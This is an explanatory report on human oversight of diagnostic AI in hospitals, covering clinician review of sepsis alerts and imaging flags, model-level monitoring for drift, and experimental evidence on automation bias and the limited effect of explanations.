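# Human oversight of diagnostic AI in hospitals: clinician review, joint clinical and data science leadership, and audits

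## What does human oversight of a diagnostic AI consist of?

Diagnostic AI is software that detects disease, estimates a patient's risk of it or suggests a diagnosis. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious areas on scans, warn staff that a patient may be deteriorating and, more recently, propose explanations for a patient's symptoms. All these tools make mistakes, and hospitals rely on people to limit the harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it.

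Human oversight in a hospital takes two forms. In case-level review, a clinician checks one output for one patient before acting on it, which is what "human in the loop" usually means. In model-level monitoring, a team tracks the tool's outputs, errors and effects across many patients. Gaube and colleagues call roughly the same two forms real-time and systemic oversight. A radiologist fixes a problem by correcting one patient's report, while a system designer who notices performance declining over many cases retrains the model.

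### Three kinds of tool

Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026). A typical image reader, which Gaube and colleagues use as an example, analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then looks at the scan and decides. The reviewer has the same image that the software processed, so an independent second reading is at least possible.

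A risk score gives the reviewer less to check, because it predicts something that may not have happened yet. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. It predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model's second version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off chosen by the hospital. Epic counted 731 hospitals using it as of August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

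Language models are the newest kind of diagnostic AI. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding one to COMPOSER, an existing sepsis score, at UC San Diego Health. When a patient's score falls in an uncertain middle range, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs such as fever, jaundice or a history of fluid loss. A separate calculator then uses those signs to rank 19 possible conditions, including sepsis. From May 2024 the system ran in two emergency departments in silent mode, producing live outputs without showing them to staff. Other language models write out a list of diagnoses directly. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that such fluent text can leave out a critical alternative or convey more certainty than the evidence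 allows.

### Counting right and wrong flags

A flag is an output that marks a patient or finding as needing attention. To judge whether a flag was right, a hospital needs a reference diagnosis, which is a later or more certain finding such as a biopsy result or the patient's course over the following days. The hospital can then calculate three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease or go on to develop it.

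Take 10,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease, and a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Without the disease | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 400 divided by 1,350, or about 30%. About seven flags in ten are therefore wrong, even though 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity sound respectable. Patients without the disease outnumber those with it nineteen to one, so a 10% error rate among them produces more flags than an 80% detection rate among the sick. The value also depends on how common the disease is: if only 1% of the patients had it, the same tool would give 80 true flags and 990 false ones, and the value would fall to about 7.5%.

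In practice, sepsis alerts can be right less often than the 30% in the example. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 31,951 hospital encounters in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Using one score per patient, they found a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false flags for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false flags for every true one. The hourly figure is probably closer to what staff experience, since they see alerts one at a time, though many hospitals mute repeats.

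The reference diagnosis can be uncertain. No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers commonly use a definition called Sepsis-3, which combines signs of organ dysfunction with evidence that clinicians suspected an infection. Wong and colleagues took that evidence from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and they acknowledge that this leaves out cases that clinicians never treated. If the software and the staff both miss a septic patient, the software is therefore counted as correct for not raising an alert. Vendors and hospitals may also use different definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher who had tested the first version of Epic's tool attributed the gap between Epic's results and the test's to this difference. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered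 imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

### One sepsis alert at both levels

Both forms of oversight apply to the output of COMPOSER, the older UC San Diego score. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the arrangement in the two emergency departments. Every hour, the software uses each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications and existing illnesses to calculate the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the data differ too much from the cases it was trained on, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score.

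When the score passes the threshold and a nurse opens the patient's chart, an alert appears with the main factors behind the score. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or a workup is already in progress, or that they will notify a physician immediately. The last answer lets the nurse message the physician from the alert. Any answer silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours. Over the first five months, the departments saw about 235 alerts a month. Nurses chose to notify a physician for more than half and closed only 5.9% without answering. Case-level review in this design has two steps, first by the nurse and then by the physician, and the nurse's answer largely determines whether the alert reaches the physician.

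The same alert also becomes part of a much larger set of data. A dashboard compares the median of each input with limits derived from the training data. If a laboratory began reporting a test in different units, for example, the median would shift at once, before anyone knew how the affected patients had fared. The team also calculates sensitivity and positive predictive value biweekly, and a written plan requires it to retrain the model if either drops below a preset threshold. Retraining had not been necessary by the time Boussina and colleagues published.

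Nurses could not do this job from the bedside, because each sees too few alerts to notice the model getting worse. Each nurse received 1.65 alerts a month, or about 20 a year. Earlier work put COMPOSER's positive predictive value at 20.1%, so about four of those would be true. If the model deteriorated until only one alert in ten was right, the nurse would see two true alerts a year, and nobody could tell that drop from chance. Across both departments, the same change would cut true alerts from roughly 560 a year to 280, but only someone with data on all the patients could see it. A loss of sensitivity is even harder to notice at the bedside, because the cases the model misses produce no alerts.

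Ordinary incident reporting does not fill this gap. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, point out that patients and families often notice harm early but seldom know that an AI tool was used in their care. Clinicians may not know either, so a consistent error can go unreported.

The dashboard has the opposite weakness, because it holds a score and an outcome but little of what explains them. Heart failure, alcohol withdrawal, internal bleeding and a blood clot in the lung can all resemble sepsis in the numbers, and the patient's history often shows which one is present. As a rough measure of how much that history matters, Shashikumar and colleagues found that adding information from the notes raised the positive predictive value from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed (72.9% to 72.1%). Part of the gain probably comes from a generous scoring rule.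 For a patient with sepsis, the researchers counted a success if sepsis appeared anywhere in the top five diagnoses; for a patient without it, they counted a false alarm only if sepsis came first. Even allowing for that, the notes evidently contained much of the information needed to recognise a false alarm.

Clinicians also see the patient, so they can notice things the AI misses. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used another sepsis tool, and an emergency physician said it "can't help you with what it can't see." Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* often bypassed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, but they also bypassed alerts about patients whom colleagues were already evaluating for sepsis. A count of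 dismissed alerts therefore doesn't show how often clinicians disagreed with the tool. Counts of false alerts can also mislead. When two physicians reviewed the charts of 50 patients whom COMPOSER's language-model version had wrongly flagged, they agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. A dashboard would count all 50 as errors, though a physician would have wanted to know about many of them.

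Good care can also distort the accuracy figures on the dashboard. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe how clinicians who act on a prediction may prevent the outcome it predicted. A patient who gets antibiotics early and never develops sepsis then counts as a false positive. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues note that alerts may prompt clinicians to order more cultures and antibiotics, which were part of how the study identified sepsis.

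### Automation bias and the two errors it produces

Case-level review protects patients only if the reviewer exercises some independent judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or the lack of one, in place of that judgment. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, Faruq and Deoras (2026) divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows a wrong flag, and errors of omission, in which a clinician misses something because the AI did not flag it.

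In the worked example, the tool creates 950 opportunities for errors of commission and 100 for errors of omission. The errors of omission may well do more damage, since untreated sepsis usually harms a patient more than an unnecessary blood test does. Yet reviewing alerts addresses only errors of commission. The nurse in San Diego responds to alerts, but a septic patient whom the software scored as low risk triggers none and depends on ordinary clinical attention. Image-reading tools are somewhat different, because a radiologist who examines the whole scan can still find a bleed the software did not mark, unless the lack of a mark led them to stop looking early.

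Reviewers often defer to the software, and hospital working conditions make this more likely. Faruq and Deoras note that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user lacks time to weigh other information. Sepsis and stroke alerts are meant to prompt urgent action. Some of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed also worried that their coworkers would gradually come to rely on the tool to decide what to do and "stop assessing."

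### Why approval before sale does not settle the matter

A hospital cannot assume that the FDA has required a clinical trial of a diagnostic AI, or reviewed it at all. By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices, and Lee and Youn found that 96.2% of them went through the 510(k) route. Under 510(k), a manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The FDA treats image analysis and sepsis alarms as medical devices, but Faruq and Deoras explain that it does not intend to enforce device requirements on certain software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to offer a differential diagnosis (a list of candidate explanations) for a clinician to review. A language model of that type could reach a ward without any FDA review.

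Stricter approval would help, but a hospital could not learn from it how a tool will perform on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own records. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a cut-off of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that used the higher cut-off from another system could miss far more cases than it expected.

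Positive predictive value at that level of sensitivity ranged from 13% to 26%, and differences in how common sepsis was do not explain the spread. Sepsis was more than twice as frequent among the encounters analysed at the University of Michigan (4.1%) as at MetroHealth in Cleveland (1.8%), which by the arithmetic above should have given Michigan the higher positive predictive value. Michigan's was lower, 13% against 20%, because its specificity was 83%, compared with 96% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suspect that complex patients and infections acquired in hospital make sepsis harder to predict. Consistent with this, the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research that found worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Hospital routine also matters,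 because the model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the definition before one was available.

Equipment can also make AI tools that read images less accurate. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a tool for diabetic eye disease that had 87% sensitivity in validation. In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity was 60% to 80% and its specificity fell as low as 14%, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures.

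A good local result does not last indefinitely either. Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment, practice or software that alters how a model performs. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually unstated, because populations, treatments and measurements keep changing. Much therefore depends on whether, after a hospital switches a tool on, the clinicians who review its outputs catch its errors and monitoring catches the errors they miss.

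## Do clinicians catch the AI's errors or defer to them?

Clinicians do both. In the experiments so far, they corrected many of the AI's errors but also got some cases wrong that they had got right on their own. Researchers usually test this by giving clinicians cases with a known reference diagnosis and an AI that is wrong about some of them. Errors seem to be hardest to catch when the AI fails to mark disease.

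### Disease the AI misses

The most direct evidence comes from breast screening in England. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten screening readers interpreted the same 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The software marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately chose mammograms on which it often failed. It had missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked something on 14 normal ones. It had correctly marked another 26 cancers and left the other six normal mammograms unmarked.

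On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. This happened even though the readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

Taib and colleagues also tracked readers' eyes and found that, on the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that this reflects reduced search effort. Reduced effort is probably only part of the explanation, since the fixation rate fell by about 6% while sensitivity nearly halved. The overall rate also doesn't show whether readers never looked at the tumour or looked at it and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Requiring readers to search the whole image would help only those who never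 looked at the tumour.

Narrower searching is not always harmful. Another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Searching this way presumably makes them more likely to miss a tumour in an area the AI did not mark.

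The main weakness of Taib's design is that every reader worked unaided first, so the result mixes the effect of the AI with anything else that changed over the six weeks. For example, the readers may have become less inclined to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Sensitivity did fall, and specificity on the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39%. The gaze data are some evidence against this explanation, because gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and a general change in the readers would probably have shown up on the other cases too.

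The set was also small. With 14 missed cancers, each one moves a reader's sensitivity by seven points, so the 32-point drop is a rough estimate. Hall reports that the researchers acknowledged other limitations, including the small number of correctly unmarked cases, the single vendor and the readers' limited experience with AI.

A pathology experiment with a randomised order found a much smaller effect. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight French pathologists grade 115 biopsy slides from the larynx, with and without AI. The AI missed six of the 39 invasive carcinomas. The pathologists caught the error in 29 of their 48 readings of those six slides, or about 60%.

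Most of the 19 failures do not look like deference. The same pathologist, working alone, had found the carcinoma in only five of them. In the other 14, the pathologist apparently missed it both with and without the AI. Overall, the AI raised the pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma from 82.7% to 88.8%, which is about 19 fewer missed carcinomas over 312 readings, even after counting the five misses that the AI seems to have caused.

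The task may explain part of the difference from the mammography result. A pathologist had to examine every slide to give it one of four grades, while a screening reader can pass over an unmarked breast quickly. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also used an ordinary test set, rather than slides chosen because the AI got them wrong.

### False flags

A false flag at least gives the reviewer a place to look. The rise in specificity in Taib's experiment suggests that experienced readers can reject false flags, but it is unclear why a false mark would make a reader less likely to recall the woman. Unaided, the typical reader would have recalled 11 of the 14 women whose normal mammograms the AI had marked, so these images evidently looked suspicious to people too.

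One possibility is that the score beside the mark was low. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report from the radiology site AuntMinnie, shows a normal mammogram on which the software marked three regions, scoring two of them 35 out of 100 and the third 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when working alone, but only two did so with AI. A reader who is already worried may well take a score of 35 as reassurance. If so, the readers were still deferring to the AI, and in this case that reduced false recalls.

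Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst, and their AI marks suspected ones on scans of the brain's blood vessels. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the AI for only one set of the scans, so the order wasn't fixed as it was in Taib's experiment. Ten of the scans had a false mark.

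The three most experienced readers, all certified neuroradiologists, rated the falsely marked vessel as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. For three residents with at most a year of neuroradiology experience, the count fell from 19 without AI to seven with it, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from nine to 21. Three board-certified general radiologists fell in between, and the change in their ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

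The residents also gained from deferring. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with AI. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans that drop could be due to chance. An inexperienced reader who follows the AI repeats its correct readings as well as its errors. That may be an improvement if the AI is better than the reader, but it leaves the hospital with only one opinion on the scan.

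A clinician who recognises a false flag may still order an unnecessary scan. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that the aneurysm existed. One reader noted that referring physicians become unsettled when they hear of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing.

Similarly, in the larynx experiment, the AI mistook three precancerous lesions for carcinoma, and the pathologists corrected all three errors, even though two of the AI's diagnoses had high confidence scores. But all of this evidence concerns images. A sepsis score doesn't show a nurse a specific spot to inspect, so false sepsis alerts may be harder to recognise than false marks on a scan.

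### How large is the effect?

The most striking figures come from an experiment that probably overstates deference. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which guides the next step in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

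| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from the journal's publisher, RSNA, described this as accuracy falling from almost 80% to less than 20% among inexperienced readers. But the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have done alone, and the 60-point gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if the inexperienced group would have chosen the correct category 50% of the time unaided, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and right ones would have raised it by about 30.

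There are other reasons not to read the gap as harm to patients. The wrong suggestions were shown with different mammograms from the right ones, and those mammograms may have been harder to read. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. Still, differences between images are unlikely to explain most of a 60-point gap, and the experiment leaves little doubt that wrong suggestions sway radiologists at every level of experience.

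*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, compared participants' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's feedback. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The gain from correct feedback made up nearly three-quarters of the overall 18.2-point gap between right and wrong feedback. That proportion could easily be different in mammography, and participants may have been slower to change their diagnoses because they had already given one before seeing the feedback.

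An experiment with six breast radiologists in Milan produced a higher figure. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, had them read 200 mammograms unaided and then with AI, after secretly shifting 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like categories by one step. When the AI's category appeared first, the radiologists followed the wrong one 36.1% of the time. Some of that may be coincidence, because two careful readers can differ by one category anyway. In other cases the researchers revealed the AI's category only after a first reading, and in 33.9% of the altered ones the radiologist changed a correct answer towards the wrong one. This is better evidence of deference, since the radiologist had just got the case right. (Heat maps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both figures.)

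A much lower figure, 7%, comes from pathology, but its denominator also includes readings where the AI was right. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 readings, an expert abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The rate among readings with wrong advice must have been higher.

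In the same experiment, the AI's figure influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own earlier figures did, with weights of 0.44 and 0.55 in a statistical model. With no time limit, the AI reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But in the 67 readings where an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, the change corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the average error.

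Physicians also defer to written advice from language models. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other could consult recommendations in which researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases. Consultation was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians used it.

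Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained an inserted error, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about 28 points. But the comparison group had unaltered advice rather than no advice, so the difference again includes the loss of helpful advice as well as the harm from flawed advice.

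The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but it cannot show whether the training was worthwhile. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of this literature, points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained comparison group. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Deference to AI may therefore be mostly an ordinary response to advice in a difficult case, and clinicians will need some independent basis for resisting it.

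### Junior and senior reviewers

Experience seems to supply part of that basis. In Dratsch's experiment, the three groups of radiologists scored within three points of each other when the AI's suggestions were right, but up to 26 points apart when they were wrong. In a department whose AI is usually right, junior and senior readers may therefore look about equally good, and nobody will see how much the juniors depend on the software until it fails.

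*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 20 radiology residents and 15 fictional breast cases written by a language model. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

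Residents in their first three years chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and in 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The drop was most worrying in malignant cases, where the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was falsely low. The senior residents' accuracy did not fall in those cases.

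The junior residents seem to have sensed that something was wrong, because their median confidence in the AI fell from 4 out of 5 when it was right to 3 when it erred. The senior residents' median confidence fell from 5 to 1. But like the radiologists who feared legal trouble over aneurysms, the residents did not always overrule the errors they noticed. Even when they had classified a case correctly on BI-RADS, they changed the management to fit the AI's wrong estimate 19.4% of the time.

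The simulation is weak evidence that hospitals need only assign the review of AI outputs to senior staff, because the residents read descriptions rather than images and the errors were blatant. When Pesapane and colleagues used errors of a single category, the most experienced readers still followed the AI 30% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced, though each group had only two people. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. The readers who lost 32 points of sensitivity in Taib's experiment were also experienced. Seniority appears to protect well against a conspicuous error or a false mark that the reader can inspect, but much less well against a plausible error or a missing mark.

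### Hard cases

AI and clinicians tend to make errors on the same cases, which limits how much clinician review can help. In the larynx experiment, the six carcinomas that the AI missed were on difficult slides, with crushed tissue, sections cut at an awkward angle or, in one case, cancer hidden beneath a normal surface. The AI missed 15.4% of carcinomas, and the pathologists working alone missed 17.3%. If those errors had been independent, both would have missed the same carcinoma in about eight of 312 readings (2.7%), but this happened in 19. Deference accounts for at most five of the 19, so the difficulty of the slides probably explains most of the excess.

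Experience affected how serious the errors were here. A specialist who accepted the AI's wrong answer on one slide recorded a high-grade precancerous lesion, which would at least lead to close attention. Less experienced pathologists followed the AI in calling carcinomas low-grade or normal. The software had displayed a low confidence score on all six slides, but the less experienced pathologists evidently did not act on it.

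Time pressure can make clinicians' errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts abandoned correct answers for wrong ones as often with the countdown as without it (19 times in 280 readings each way), but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, by 27.8 percentage points on average instead of 19.4. The AI's weight in the final estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. The researchers acknowledge that a countdown is a crude imitation of a busy clinic, but larger errors and more reliance on the AI are what one would expect under time pressure.

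Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear difference in deference between benign, intermediate and malignant cases, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference. The odds of following the AI in an intermediate case could have been anywhere from slightly lower than in a malignant case to five times as high.

### Do artificial error rates distort the results?

The main objection to these experiments is that the AI was wrong far more often than a tool in clinical use would be. Its output was wrong on 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's and Pesapane's experiments, 47% in Taib's, and half in Kim's experiment, the residents' simulation and the Pakistani trial. Sánchez therefore accepts Dratsch's result as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how much harm such advice does in routine screening. AuntMinnieEurope's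 *AI can mislead radiologists* gives a similar caution about the Milan experiment.

Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate deference. Dratsch and colleagues showed their readers ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and Kim and colleagues demonstrated five correct marks to build trust. Clinicians who use a tool for months have more chance to learn where it fails. No patient depended on the answers, so participants may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

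Rare errors also do less total harm, even if clinicians defer to each one just as readily. Suppose that eight in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, about the rate in a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, and that the AI misses a fifth of those cancers. A reader would then see about 1.6 cancers that the AI had missed per 1,000 mammograms, whereas Taib's readers saw 14 in 60. If deference lowered readers' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 points, as it did in Taib's experiment, they would miss about one more cancer for every 2,000 women screened. Screening trials are needed to determine whether the AI's help outweighs that loss.

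The objection is wrong about false flags, however, because flags in these experiments were more likely to be correct than many flags in practice. Half of the flagged scans in Kim and colleagues' experiment were true positives. They also work through an example in which 2% of people scanned have an aneurysm and the AI has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. At those rates, about 16% of all scans would carry a false flag and fewer than 2% a true one, or roughly nine false flags for every true one. Sepsis alerts in the Boston study had a similar ratio, with about six false alerts for every true one.

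Clinicians who see mostly false flags have good reason to discount them and may discount true ones as well. This happened to some correct AI diagnoses in the larynx experiment, even without many false flags. Besides the 19 carcinomas that both the AI and the pathologist missed, in about 15 readings the AI correctly identified a carcinoma and the pathologist downgraded it to a precancerous lesion. The AI's confidence was high in 12 of those readings.

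Missed disease is different, because an unmarked image in screening is almost always normal. Readers who trust the AI on unmarked images will nearly always be right, so they get very little practice at noticing the exceptions. Hall quotes Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on Taib's experiment, as saying that readers used to a good AI may also overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Taib's set was two-thirds cancers, which gave readers reason to stay suspicious, but they still missed most of the cancers that the AI had not marked. They might be less vigilant in ordinary screening, where more than 99 mammograms in 100 are normal.

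Long use of AI could also weaken the skill reviewers need to catch its errors. The evidence is a study of colonoscopy in Poland, which Sánchez reviews. In the three months before four centres introduced AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without AI. Different patients or the time of year could explain some of the drop, and three months is too short to show that it lasts.

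None of these experiments compared a rarely wrong AI with a frequently wrong one, so the size of the effect in practice remains uncertain.

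## Which review designs reduce deference?

Some designs reduce deference a little, but none comes close to ending it. Placing a warning beside each AI recommendation has worked best so far. Explanations of the AI's output, which regulators have encouraged, have mostly not helped clinicians notice its errors.

A good design must also keep clinicians willing to accept correct advice. A hospital could end deference by persuading its staff to ignore the AI, but they would then miss cancers and aneurysms that only the AI finds. Average accuracy is a poor measure of deference because it can rise when clinicians follow more correct advice, even if they still follow just as much incorrect advice.

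### Explanations

Explanations are meant to show clinicians what the AI relied on, so that they can tell when it relied on the wrong thing. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment that tested two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some of the advice came with a local explanation, a box around the suspicious area, and the rest came with a global explanation, a set of similar images from earlier cases.

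When the AI's advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. On these figures, local explanations lead to higher average accuracy than global ones for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But they did not help physicians catch errors, and physicians spent less time considering advice that came with them, whether or not it was right. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

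In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or some combination. The clinicians diagnosed two cases alone and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had most influenced the model, while the rest saw the predictions without explanations.

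The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, lists the models' biases. One model always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, and another always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third rated COPD as likely whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Explaining biased AI predictions with heat maps did not clearly reduce the harm to clinicians' accuracy. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference of 2.3 points that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, as expected from models that wrongly classified disease as likely.

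The failure is striking because the heat maps should have revealed the models' bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one in which the model highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, and ignored the lungs. Some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed that patient with pneumonia. Flaws in a commercial tool's heat maps would probably be less obvious.

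Specialists may do better than these participants, who were not radiologists. Heat maps seemed to help the six breast radiologists in the Milan experiment. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a larger experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

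Language models can give written explanations, which should be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as part of a ranked list of five possibilities with brief justifications. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

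Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they came with reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when they came with little or none. These figures do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. The benefit more likely came from better advice and from radiologists accepting correct advice more often. GPT-4 was correct on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it didn't.

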